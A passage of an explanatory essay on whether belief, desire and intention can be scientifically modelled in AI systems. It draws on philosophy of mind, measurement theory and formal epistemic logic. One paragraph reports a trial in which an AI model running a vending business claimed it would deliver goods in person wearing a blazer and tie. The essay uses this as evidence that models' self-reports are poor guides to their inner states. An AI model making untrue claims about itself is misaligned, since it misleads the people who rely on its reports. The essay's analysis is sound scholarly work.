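# Whether belief and other intentional concepts can be scientifically modelled in AI systems

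## What is a belief, and what would a scientific model of one need?

Belief, desire and intention are called intentional concepts because they refer to mental states that are about something. "Intentional" here does not mean "done on purpose". People use these concepts to explain and predict what others do. For example, we might say that Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology. Users and engineers now talk about AI systems in the same way. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists disagree about whether such talk can be made exact, so that "the system believes that it will rain" would have a definition and a measured value, as "the water is at 40 degrees" does.

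A chess program stores the board as a table of numbers. On each turn it lists the legal moves, plays them forward for several moves on each side, and scores the resulting positions, counting nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn. If the opponent's bishop attacks the queen, most lines of play that leave the queen in place end up about nine points worse than those that move it, so the program moves the queen. We could also explain the move by saying that the program believes its queen is in danger and wants to keep it. Both accounts predict the same move. The first is exact, but nobody could work through it by hand during a game. A club player can use the second without ever having seen the code, but it is unclear what in the machine would make it true or false.

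### The basic terms

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true, which need not involve uncertainty or long reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), like most contemporary philosophers, classes belief as a propositional attitude, a state that relates a subject to a proposition. A proposition is whatever a sentence expresses, and "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else may doubt it or fear it. The proposition is the content of each of these states.

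Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why an observer of an AI system needs to identify both a proposition and the system's attitude towards it. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition leaves open whether the system believes it, aims to bring it about, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Belief also differs from desire in that it is a mistake to believe something false, but not to desire something that isn't the case.

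Beliefs come in degrees, called credences, which are written as probabilities between 0 and 1. The standard approach infers a credence from bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open, so their credence is 0.75. But a good model of credence is not yet a model of outright belief, because a person can have a high credence in something without believing it outright. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the outcome as unsettled, while believing outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school.

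A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not the system wants it in the human sense. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has the goal of keeping the room at that temperature.

Beliefs can also be either standing or active. A person asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. That belief is standing (philosophers say "dispositional") and becomes active ("occurrent") when the person uses it to answer a question. In the chess program, the stored value of nine points for a queen resembles a standing belief, and the low score for this position resembles an active one.

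### Five accounts of belief

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the present debate about belief to the arrival of functionalism in the mid-20th century. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, observes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. Five families of theories are relevant here.

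Representationalists hold that a believer has an internal state with the content of the belief, and that this state plays the belief's role in inference and planning. Jerry Fodor described such states as sentences in an inner language of thought, while Fred Dretske described them as states whose function is to track features of the world. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects representationalism, called it probably the dominant view.

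Dispositionalists hold that believing it is raining means having a pattern of tendencies, such as saying so when asked, reaching for an umbrella, and showing surprise at a dry street. They treat the internal mechanism behind these tendencies as incidental. Liberal versions of the view also include private tendencies, such as feeling the surprise.

Functionalists think a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects. Perception and inference produce it, and together with a desire it produces intentions. On this view, a state can be a belief whatever it is made of, just as a hard drive can be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers.

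Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs an observer would attribute to it under the best interpretation of its behaviour as rational. Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs, accepted that a sufficiently complex chess machine would have them. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to attribute beliefs even to thermostats.

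Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland deny that beliefs exist. They consider folk psychology a prescientific theory and think a mature neuroscience will drop the concept of belief, as chemistry dropped phlogiston.

These families overlap, since Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and Dennett combined functionalism with interpretationism. But they lead to different conclusions about some systems. Dennett described a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early. This tendency results from many programmed strategies acting together, and no line of code says "get the queen out early" or could quickly be shown to imply it. Someone who looks only at behaviour can say the program believes it should get its queen out early. A strict representationalist cannot, and one who did so because of the pattern in its play would have more or less adopted the rival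 view. The dispute matters in practice because it determines whether researchers should look for beliefs in a machine's internal states or in its behaviour.

It is difficult to infer a belief from behaviour because, as Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957, how a person acts on one belief depends on her other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella for that reason only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not enjoy getting wet. A belief may also not show in behaviour at all. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to act as if he did not. Anyone who measures beliefs through behaviour is therefore measuring several mental states at once.

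### Belief without consciousness

According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), most theories posit no necessary connection between having beliefs and having conscious experience. The paper concludes that language agents (systems that use a language model to act) have beliefs and desires under every viable interpretationist theory, and under every viable dispositionalist theory that does not take conscious feeling into account.

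Some philosophers tie belief to conscious experience. Declan Smithies argues that to believe something just is to feel conviction or to be disposed to feel it. Schwitzgebel makes a weaker claim in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He counts inner speech and feelings of surprise among the dispositions that make up a belief, because people who ask what a friend believes care about her inner life as well as what she will do. On his view, an entity with no experience would be a borderline believer at best.

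Schwitzgebel also offers a way to model AI systems even if belief requires consciousness. He defines "belief\*" as belief with the conscious part removed. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it would consistently output this when asked and would frequently output text consistent with it where the fact is relevant. Chalmers similarly uses "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat has, and Friedl and colleagues represent an AI system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, without any commitment to mind or consciousness. If Smithies is right, this research measures something other than belief, but its predictions are no better or worse for that.

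### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In training, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights so that the tokens that come next in the text get higher probabilities. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers to turn it into an assistant. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt is the text that the user or developer supplies at the start.

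As the network processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The weights stay the same between conversations, while the activations change with every token, so Chalmers places standing attitudes in the weights and active ones in the activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations, such as whether the sentence just processed is true. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it as a belief.

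The same weights can produce a polite assistant or, with another prompt, a character who insists the earth is flat. Such a character, with its own apparent views and habits, is called a persona. Personas make it hard to say what holds a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) lists three candidates: the base model, one instance of it processing a particular text, or the model in a particular persona. If the model says the earth is round in one conversation and flat in the next, then either one believer contradicts itself or two believers disagree, depending on which candidate is the believer.

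### Four tests, and the case of temperature

Temperature was once like belief, in that everyone could tell hot from cold but nobody could put a number on it. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) retells the historian Hasok Chang's argument that measuring temperature was an achievement before it became routine. A scientific model of belief would have to repeat that achievement in four respects.

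A scientific model of belief needs a definition that does not rest on intuition. Temperature, for example, cannot be defined by how warm something feels, because lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold. According to lecture notes from NYU, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, looked for a concept of temperature independent of any particular thermometer. A definition of belief meets this requirement if two people who disagree about whether machines think could apply it to the same system and get the same answer. Schwitzgebel's account does not meet it, because he holds that no finite list gives the dispositions that make up a belief and trusts ordinary speakers to recognise new ones, but he does not offer the account for this purpose. The betting definition of credence does better, though it covers only subjects that can take bets.

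A scientific model of belief also needs a measuring procedure. Thermometers need fixed points, and in the eighteenth century even the boiling point of water was unsteady enough that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to standardize thermometry. Even with fixed points, thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 degrees can disagree in between if they contain different liquids. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, notes on Chang's book of that name, reproduces his comparison, in which alcohol reads 44 and water 26 when mercury reads 50. To find out which is right, one would already have to know the true temperature.

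Belief raises the same measurement problem as heat. We could try to measure a language model's belief by the probability it states, the bets it accepts or a probe on its activations, and these three instruments may disagree. The notes list four possible attitudes for the case of heat: say that each instrument defines its own quantity (operationalism), pick an instrument by convention, prefer whichever instrument makes the laws simplest, or insist that there is a single true value and at most one instrument gives it. Anyone who reports "the model's belief" from one instrument has taken a position on this question, usually without arguing for it.

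The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces an old dispute over what makes a psychological quantity measurable. The physicist Norman Campbell denied that sensations are measurable because nobody can lay them end to end like rods, a standard that would also rule out belief. The psychologist S. S. Stevens accepted any consistent, non-random rule for assigning numbers, which would let in almost anything. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey offered a middle way by showing how to measure two attributes from their joint effect alone, as with the effect of temperature and pressure on the volume of a gas. This is encouraging for measuring belief and desire, which we also observe only through their joint effect on behaviour.

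A model must also make predictions that could fail. For example, if one block of iron is at 80 degrees and another is at 20, the first will cool and the second will warm when they touch. Belief attributions often make no such predictions, because almost any of them can be made to fit the behaviour by adding a suitable desire. Smolin and Wilder tested predictions that could fail. They took 500 cases in each of three settings, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and asked language models for 16 different judgements or decisions on every case. They used some of the answers to infer one number per case, the supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the answers they had held back. For highly capable language models, the predictions put the held-back answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per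 cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker language models, which shows that the hypothesis could fail. Smolin and Wilder also point out that a single number can encode any behaviour if the formulas connecting it to the answers are flexible enough, so they required the chance of choosing an action to move in only one direction as the belief rises.

The remaining test is whether the model states how far the measured value is unique. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. Both scales carry the same information, so only what the conversion preserves describes the world. It preserves equality of differences but not ratios, which is why water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because its zero is not arbitrary. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* explains that, in the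 received view, the permissible conversions define a type of scale. Probabilities permit no conversions, so a model that assigns a credence of 0.7 makes a strong claim. Claims about utility, the numerical counterpart of desire, are weaker, and Chalmers sees no obvious absolute scale for it.

The formula that Smolin and Wilder use for yes-or-no decisions shows how easily the claim can outrun the data. With *z* for the degree of belief and *j* for the decision, it reads

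logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> · logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), and α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> are numbers fitted to each decision. Now stretch and shift logit(*z*) by the same amounts in every case, and adjust the two fitted numbers to compensate. Every predicted decision stays as it was. Decisions by themselves thus fix the belief only as Celsius fixes temperature, with the zero and the unit left open. The scale becomes that of a probability because a second formula ties *z* to the probabilities that the model itself states.

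That sort of freedom is harmless because a formula converts any version into any other. Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson accepted a more serious sort: two contradictory attributions of beliefs and desires may fit all of a subject's behaviour equally well, and there may then be no fact about which is correct. This problem has no parallel in the history of the thermometer, and it is one reason some philosophers have thought an exact science of belief impossible.

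## When is it reasonable to say that a machine believes something?

If contradictory attributions of belief can fit the same behaviour, we need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. McCarthy (1979) proposed one in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, starting with about the simplest machine that anyone has credited with beliefs.

### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy attributes three possible beliefs to it ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and the goal that the room should be OK. He attributes to it no beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. The thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because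 those words belong to our language and not to anything inside the thermostat.

McCarthy conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke. He said that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For a thermostat, the attribution is legitimate but nearly useless. It becomes more useful as the machine gets harder to inspect.

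For example, suppose a computer shared by many people won't run one user's program. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that he has used up his quota, or that the program needs something unavailable. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about the system's code. Attributing beliefs is useful even when the technician has all the code, because he usually can't observe what state the system is in at a given moment, and a simulation of the system and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. Attributing beliefs can also support general statements about what the system will do, which no finite number of simulations could establish.

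McCarthy thought that some mental concepts have a definite meaning only inside a simplified theory of the system. For example, he explains a deliberate action as an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. To check this, we have to change the intention and hold everything else fixed, which may not be possible in the real system. Suppose that, in a theory, a quantity *u* depends on *x*, *y* and *z*, and equals 3 when all of them are 1 and 5 when only *x* is increased to 2. In that theory, "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true when all three are 1. In the real system, increasing *x* might also increase *y*, and *u* might then have a different value.

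He compares this with two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees or because he had his weight on the wrong ski. They watch a film and agree that it was the knees. They can settle the question because they share a theory of skiing in which knee bend and weight placement vary separately. But a concept that depends on a theory in this way can't be more precise than the theory, and it may seem to disappear when examined too closely. This limitation alone doesn't make a concept unscientific. Temperature shares it, since a single molecule has no temperature.

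### Judging a whole assignment of beliefs

*B*(*s*, *p*) means that the machine believes *p* when it is in state *s*. For the thermostat, *B* is a table with three lines. McCarthy thought no single formula could give the right table for every machine in every environment. He therefore defined a condition on the table, β(*W*, *M*, *B*), which holds if *B* is a good assignment of beliefs to machine *M* in world *W*. He called this a second-order structural definition. It is second-order because it applies to a whole assignment of beliefs, and structural because the assignment depends on the machine's internal state as well as its behaviour.

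He gives seven criteria for a good assignment:

- It includes the obvious consequences of the beliefs it assigns.
- The beliefs change at a reasonable pace, and new ones come from inference, observation or messages.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- Together with the assigned goals they make the behaviour rational, so that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- Whatever the machine asserts is among its beliefs, unless the assignment also gives it a goal that involves lying.
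- Where necessary, the assignment includes beliefs about the machine's own knowledge.
- Of two assignments that account for the same outputs and changes of state, the one with fewer beliefs is better. A stone therefore gets none.

A machine believes a proposition if every reasonably good assignment of beliefs to the machine includes it. Rival assignments thus leave a machine with fewer beliefs, but they don't make the concept of belief useless. McCarthy also expected serious rivals to be rare. He compared finding an assignment to breaking a cipher, where we can hardly ever prove that a solution is the only one, yet two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. If rivals were common, he argued, we would keep running into unresolvable ambiguities about what our acquaintances believe.

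McCarthy is guessing about how tightly a machine's behaviour and internal states constrain which beliefs we can assign to it. His own example, a thermostat, is too simple to constrain them much. He describes a second way to assign beliefs to it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it isn't clear which assignment is better. His criteria also contain words such as "obvious" and "reasonable", with no rule for weighing one criterion against another, so two people could apply them to the same machine and get different answers. McCarthy wanted to keep some of this vagueness so that the definition would cover a family of cases, though others have since tried to define belief mathematically for any system.

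### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. In the physical stance, we work from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature. In the design stance, we work from the program and what each part is for, assuming nothing is broken. In the intentional stance, we ask which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has.

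Each step from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance makes prediction easier but adds an assumption. The design stance fails if a part malfunctions, and the intentional stance fails if the design is poor. We can predict what a flooded machine will do only from the physical stance. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like a human player. A repairer could take the physical stance towards the same machine without contradiction.

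At this point Dennett declined to say that the computer really has beliefs. His definition requires only that we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, and he thought the predictions would be the same if we called them "belief-analogues". McCarthy largely agreed but thought Dennett was too generous to the chess programs of the day. He thought they had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and that this explained many of their weaknesses.

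In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett set out the method step by step. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. His earlier paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat on the left and cheese on the right. The mouse ought to believe that they are there, and it ought to want to eat and to avoid being eaten, so we predict that it will go right. We don't need to know anything about its brain. Dennett now said that any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and over a wide range, is a believer in the full sense.

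Dennett's view seems to make belief depend on the observer, a worry he answered in *Real Patterns* (1991) with pictures made of dots. Suppose 900 dots form black and white bars, except that nine dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Giving a short rule for the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions takes little more than 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to identify one dot among 900. The pattern is real because this shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If a random half of the dots were the wrong colour, the rule would not shorten the description.

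Dennett held that beliefs are patterns in behaviour. Someone who calculated the path of every molecule in a mouse could predict where it would go, but might miss that mice with different brains and different starting points all end up at the cheese. On this view, it is correct to attribute beliefs when doing so captures such a pattern.

This also limits how far an attribution can be rescued by adding suitable beliefs and desires. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that they are rational. But each revision makes the description longer, as listing another misplaced dot does, and an attribution that needs constant repair eventually becomes no shorter than a full record of the behaviour.

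### When does a goal explain more than a mechanism?

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett liked the intentional stance but thought Dennett had not said what behaviour must be like to justify it. Bennett (1983) wrote in *Cognitive ethology* that, without an underlying theory of goal-directed behaviour, the stance only expresses a liking for one way of talking, "a kind of dim poetry".

Bennett's own theory starts with facts of the form "if this animal does *A* now, it will soon reach *G*". An animal with the goal of eating kills when killing will lead to eating, and climbs when climbing will, but it doesn't do everything that would bring it food. If Bennett decided to feed it only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, it wouldn't do so unless something informed it of the arrangement. He therefore generalises that the animal does *A* whenever it has *registered* that *A* will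 lead to *G*. He considers belief a more demanding kind of registration.

He then gives a rule for choosing between explanations. If one mechanical generalisation covers everything that the goal explains, the mechanical explanation is preferable because it is more basic. The explanation by goals is justified if it unites a class of events that no single mechanical generalisation covers. Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards, but it turns out that it always makes the same movement when it meets a certain smell. A researcher can give it other evidence of leopards and arrange things so that it needs a different movement to escape. If it still escapes, even if only after some chance to learn, the goal explains behaviour that the response to the smell does not.

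A defender of Dennett can reply that people successfully predicted what mice would do long before anyone had such a theory. The defender can add that Dennett's 1971 paper says the intentional stance is useful when the physical and design stances are impractical and we have reason to think the system is well designed, as natural selection gives us for animals. That is enough for someone playing chess against a computer, but a scientist who wants to know whether a particular system has beliefs also needs to know what experiment to do, and she can work that out from Bennett's rule.

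A single thermostat fails Bennett's rule because one mechanical rule covers everything it does. If the wire to the furnace breaks, it has no other way to warm the room. McCarthy defended the attribution by arguing that thermostats have many different mechanisms but the same three beliefs. By Bennett's rule, attributing beliefs to thermostats as a class may then be justified, even though it adds nothing to the explanation of any single thermostat.

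### The look-up table

Ned Block described a different kind of counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next reply. It would converse as well as an intelligent human for that hour, but only by matching strings of letters. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced. His argument is also a problem for the idea that belief is a pattern in behaviour, because the intentional stance would work perfectly on this machine.

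One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10<sup>80</sup> sequences, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these are nonsense, but an hour's conversation has thousands of words, so even the sensible conversations would far outnumber the atoms. A real machine that converses well must construct its replies from a much smaller store of information. Block could answer that a definition must also be correct for imaginable cases. I think his machine counts against defining belief by behaviour, but that behaviour is still good evidence about machines people can build. A language model, for instance, cannot store a reply for every prompt, though this doesn't settle whether the way it produces replies resembles believing.

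Another reply is to accept the consequence. Schwitzgebel uses the name "superficialism" for views on which belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on deep facts about the brain or cognitive architecture. In Dennett's version, the surface is behaviour in an environment, so a creature made of solid balsa wood would think plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone who thinks so. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so he could deny that Block's machine is a full believer without appealing to its look-up table.

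Schwitzgebel defends the general view by imagining two friends, Trina and Jordan, who act, feel and reason in the same ways but have different deep architectures. Suppose we used "belief" only for Trina's states and "schmelief" for Jordan's. We would soon want a word for what these states have in common, and we would use that word for most purposes, including for new acquaintances whose architecture we didn't know. Some philosophers object that a scientific account should describe the architecture. He replies that psychologists study extraversion scientifically without defining it by a brain mechanism.

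Looking inside a machine is still more useful than one might expect, because surface facts include what the system would do in untried situations, and knowledge of the mechanism is often the best guide to that. The same holds for "belief\*", his version of belief without the conscious part, though he expects people to forget the asterisk.

### Language models

Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2022, argues for more caution. If we ask a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan says, we have really asked which words are likely to follow ours, given the statistics of a huge body of human text. He distinguishes the bare model from the larger system around it. The bare model cannot check a statement against the world and revise it, and he thinks this ability is part of what we mean by belief. He accepts "the model knows"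 as convenient shorthand, and he allows that the case for ascribing belief is stronger for systems that can perceive and act.

Many AI systems can now check their statements against the world. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that current assistants analyse images and video, search the web and operate other software. He also rejects the simpler argument that a model has no beliefs because it is "just" predicting tokens. Explaining how a system works doesn't rule out describing it in psychological terms. If it did, a full explanation of the brain would show that humans have no beliefs. Shanahan's point about checking statements against the world is better than the token-prediction argument, but it applies to fewer systems than it did.

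What models say about themselves is still poor evidence of their inner states. They learn from text full of people's descriptions of such states, so they would produce similar descriptions whether or not they had the states themselves. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, a version of its model Claude running a vending business said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. McCarthy's criteria leave three unattractive ways to handle this: attribute to the system an absurd belief about having a body, attribute to it a goal that involves lying, or make an exception to the rule that its assertions are among its beliefs. His criteria can more easily accommodate a model that contradicts itself in different conversations, because *B*(*s*, *p*) lets beliefs vary with the state of the machine. But beliefs that vary with every change of wording would still count against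 the assignment of beliefs to the machine.

Shanahan and colleagues later suggested treating a model's conversation as role play, so that we can use the language of belief as we do for characters in a play. Shevlin objects that we understand a character's behaviour through an actor, who has real beliefs and intentions. Without an actor, it is hard to explain how a model keeps a consistent character while taking in new information and cooperating with others.

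He proposes instead that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents" with limited beliefs and desires. He distinguishes deep mental concepts from shallow ones. Nausea is deep because it involves particular bodily mechanisms, so we shouldn't expect a language model to have it. We usually attribute belief from stable patterns of behaviour, which makes it a shallow concept. Beliefs also vary in several ways, such as how far they respond to evidence, how widely they figure in inference, and how much emotion goes with them. This is true even of human beliefs. People with Capgras delusion, for example, firmly maintain that an impostor has replaced a relative, but don't seem to work out what would follow if that were true. A chess computer's states are useful only within the game, whereas a language model's states cover almost every subject that people write about, although many of those it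 forms during a conversation are lost when the conversation ends.

Some theories of belief would still exclude these systems. One requires that contrary evidence put the believer into an unpleasant state that motivates a response, and Shevlin doubts that language models would qualify. He replies that whether belief requires such a state depends on what we want to explain. For comparison, vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of receptor, and a theory of vertebrate vision may require the vertebrate kind while a theory of animal vision may not. This seems right to me. But Shevlin treats belief as a matter of degree without giving a scale for any of his dimensions or a rule for combining them, so we can't say how much more of a believer a language model is than a chess computer.

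### Does usefulness show that the beliefs are real?

For Dennett, being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats this predictability only as evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence of an ability to drive but isn't the ability itself. He argues that we believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and that we have the same sort of reason to think a system has beliefs and goals if we can't explain it well without them. He thinks a machine can be truly described both as an algorithm and as having beliefs, against the objection that the second description is only a useful heuristic. A computer, for example, both conducts electricity and runs applications, and software engineers couldn't do their work without describing it in the second way.

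Critics also point out that training rewards a language model for predicting tokens, not for believing truths. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict tokens, so whether models have them is largely an empirical question.

In List's analysis of control, a state makes the difference to an action if the system would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. This is close to McCarthy's test for a deliberate action. It suggests that a belief helps explain what a system does if changing the belief-like state reliably changes the behaviour, and no lower-level variable controls that behaviour equally well.

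Whether an explanation is indispensable, though, depends on who is using it. McCarthy imagined robots living inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. They know all the physics of their world and its initial state, but any simulation they run is slower than the world. He claimed, without a proof, that they would need to attribute beliefs to one another to do well. If he was right, anyone who has to act in time needs the intentional stance, even with perfect knowledge of the laws. But this need might only reflect how slowly the robots compute. The comparison with gravity also overstates the case for belief, because "the model believes *p*" often has a rival explanation, "the model reproduces what people write about *p*", which predicts many of the same answers.

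A theory can be useful even when what it describes doesn't exist. Sailors have long navigated by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. Their success shows that the stars appear in regular positions, even though there is no sphere. The success of the intentional stance likewise shows that a system's behaviour has a pattern. Dennett thought beliefs are such patterns, in which case wide and reliable success is enough to make the attribution true. If they are instead internal states that produce the pattern, as Fodor thought, someone still has to find those states and show that the behaviour depends on them.

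## Can belief be defined mathematically for any system?

McCarthy's criteria for a good assignment of beliefs leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them. Since the mid-1980s, computer scientists have proposed exact definitions. The first is for knowledge, which is easier to define than belief.

### Knowledge as correlation

One way to find out what a machine knows is to look for sentences stored in its memory. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) contrasted this with an approach he called situated automata, in which a machine's knowledge depends on how its state relates to the state of its environment. Suppose a car's warning light comes on only when the oil is low. On this approach, a car whose light is on knows that its oil is low, even though it stores no sentence about oil.

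*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) gives an exact definition of knowledge. It describes a system by its global state, which consists of the state of the environment and the local state of each component. A component knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible global state in which that component has the same local state. So a single machine in state *s* knows *p* if *p* is true in every situation compatible with *s*.

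Engineers were already reasoning this way about networks. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the example of a computer that sends data in packets. Once the computer receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. This reasoning is sound because the receiver acknowledges a packet only after it arrives, so the packet has arrived in every situation in which the sender's memory contains the acknowledgement.

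On this definition, a machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Let *S* be the set of situations compatible with the machine's state. The machine knows *p* exactly when *p* is true everywhere in *S*. If it knows *p* and also knows that *p* implies *q*, then both are true everywhere in *S*, so *q* is too. The machine therefore knows *q* without having to do any reasoning.

In an example from Leslie Kaelbling, quoted in the 1994 overview *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a programmer specifies that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. A compiler turns this into a simple circuit with an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. The circuit contains none of the programmer's statements about rain, and all the inference took place before anyone switched it on. *The synthesis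 of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) introduced Rex, a language for building machines with informational properties that can be proved in this way.

Knowledge in this sense is very unlike human knowledge. A computer that stores a 600-digit number knows the number's prime factors, even if no existing computer could find them, because the factors are the same in every situation in which it stores that number. A machine also knows what it doesn't know. If *p* is false somewhere in *S*, then "the machine doesn't know *p*" is true everywhere in *S*, because the machine is in the same state throughout. Philosophers have objected to both properties as descriptions of people. Fagin and colleagues reply that the properties are uncontroversial here because designers use this concept of knowledge to reason about a machine from the outside, and the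 machine can't answer questions based on such knowledge.

The definition is precise enough to prove theorems, including some surprising ones. Fagin and colleagues imagine two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice doesn't know whether it is raining in San Francisco. She does know that either it is raining and Bob knows this, or it isn't raining and Bob doesn't know that it isn't. This situation is impossible if the robots never forget anything, first observe the weather separately, and then exchange only honest messages, which the weather doesn't affect. If it were dry, Bob could tell Alice "I don't know that it is raining", and she would conclude that it was dry. The robots would have discovered the weather just by talking, which is impossible when neither had any information about it. So it must be raining. Since this argument holds in every situation compatible with Alice's state, she knows that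 it is raining, which contradicts the starting assumption.

If the fact is "the line between us works", the same state of knowledge is easy to reach. Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. He now knows that the line works, while she doesn't know whether her message got through. The earlier proof fails here because Bob can't send a message over a broken line. What a machine can know therefore depends on which situations count as possible, and the definition leaves that choice to the modeller.

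This matters for sensors that make mistakes. If the oil light comes on by mistake in even one possible situation, the car never knows that its oil is low. A language model that reads "it is raining" in a prompt is in the same state whether the user is telling the truth or lying, so it knows what the prompt contains but not that it is raining. And because only true things can be known, the definition cannot describe false beliefs, so we need probabilities for those.

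### Belief as a probability distribution

Suppose a robot stands in front of a door and can't tell directly whether it is open. It starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is. Its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, so it reads "open" with probability 0.8 if the door is open and 0.2 if the door is closed. When the sensor reads "open", Bayes' rule gives the new credence by dividing the probability that the door is open and the sensor reads "open" by the total probability of that reading:

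(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the sensor reads "open" again, and its errors are independent of one another, the robot starts from 0.8 and does the same calculation:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

A "closed" reading would take it back to 0.8. If the door can move, the robot must also account for possible movement between readings. For example, if an open door has a one in ten chance of closing before the second reading, and a closed door stays closed, the credence drops from 0.8 to 0.72 before the reading and then rises to about 0.91. Engineers call this repeated calculation Bayesian filtering. The door's position is the hidden state, and the robot's belief is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states.

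It is clear enough what such a belief is when a programmer has stored the number 0.94 in a variable called "probability that door is open". But what about a machine without any such variable? Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test for any machine whose physical workings we know. We choose an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state of the machine a probability distribution over some hidden states. We also choose a model of how the hidden states change and produce the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input takes the machine from state *m* to state *m*′, the belief assigned to *m*′ is the one that Bayes' rule gives for the belief assigned to *m* and that input. For a machine that isn't random, this means

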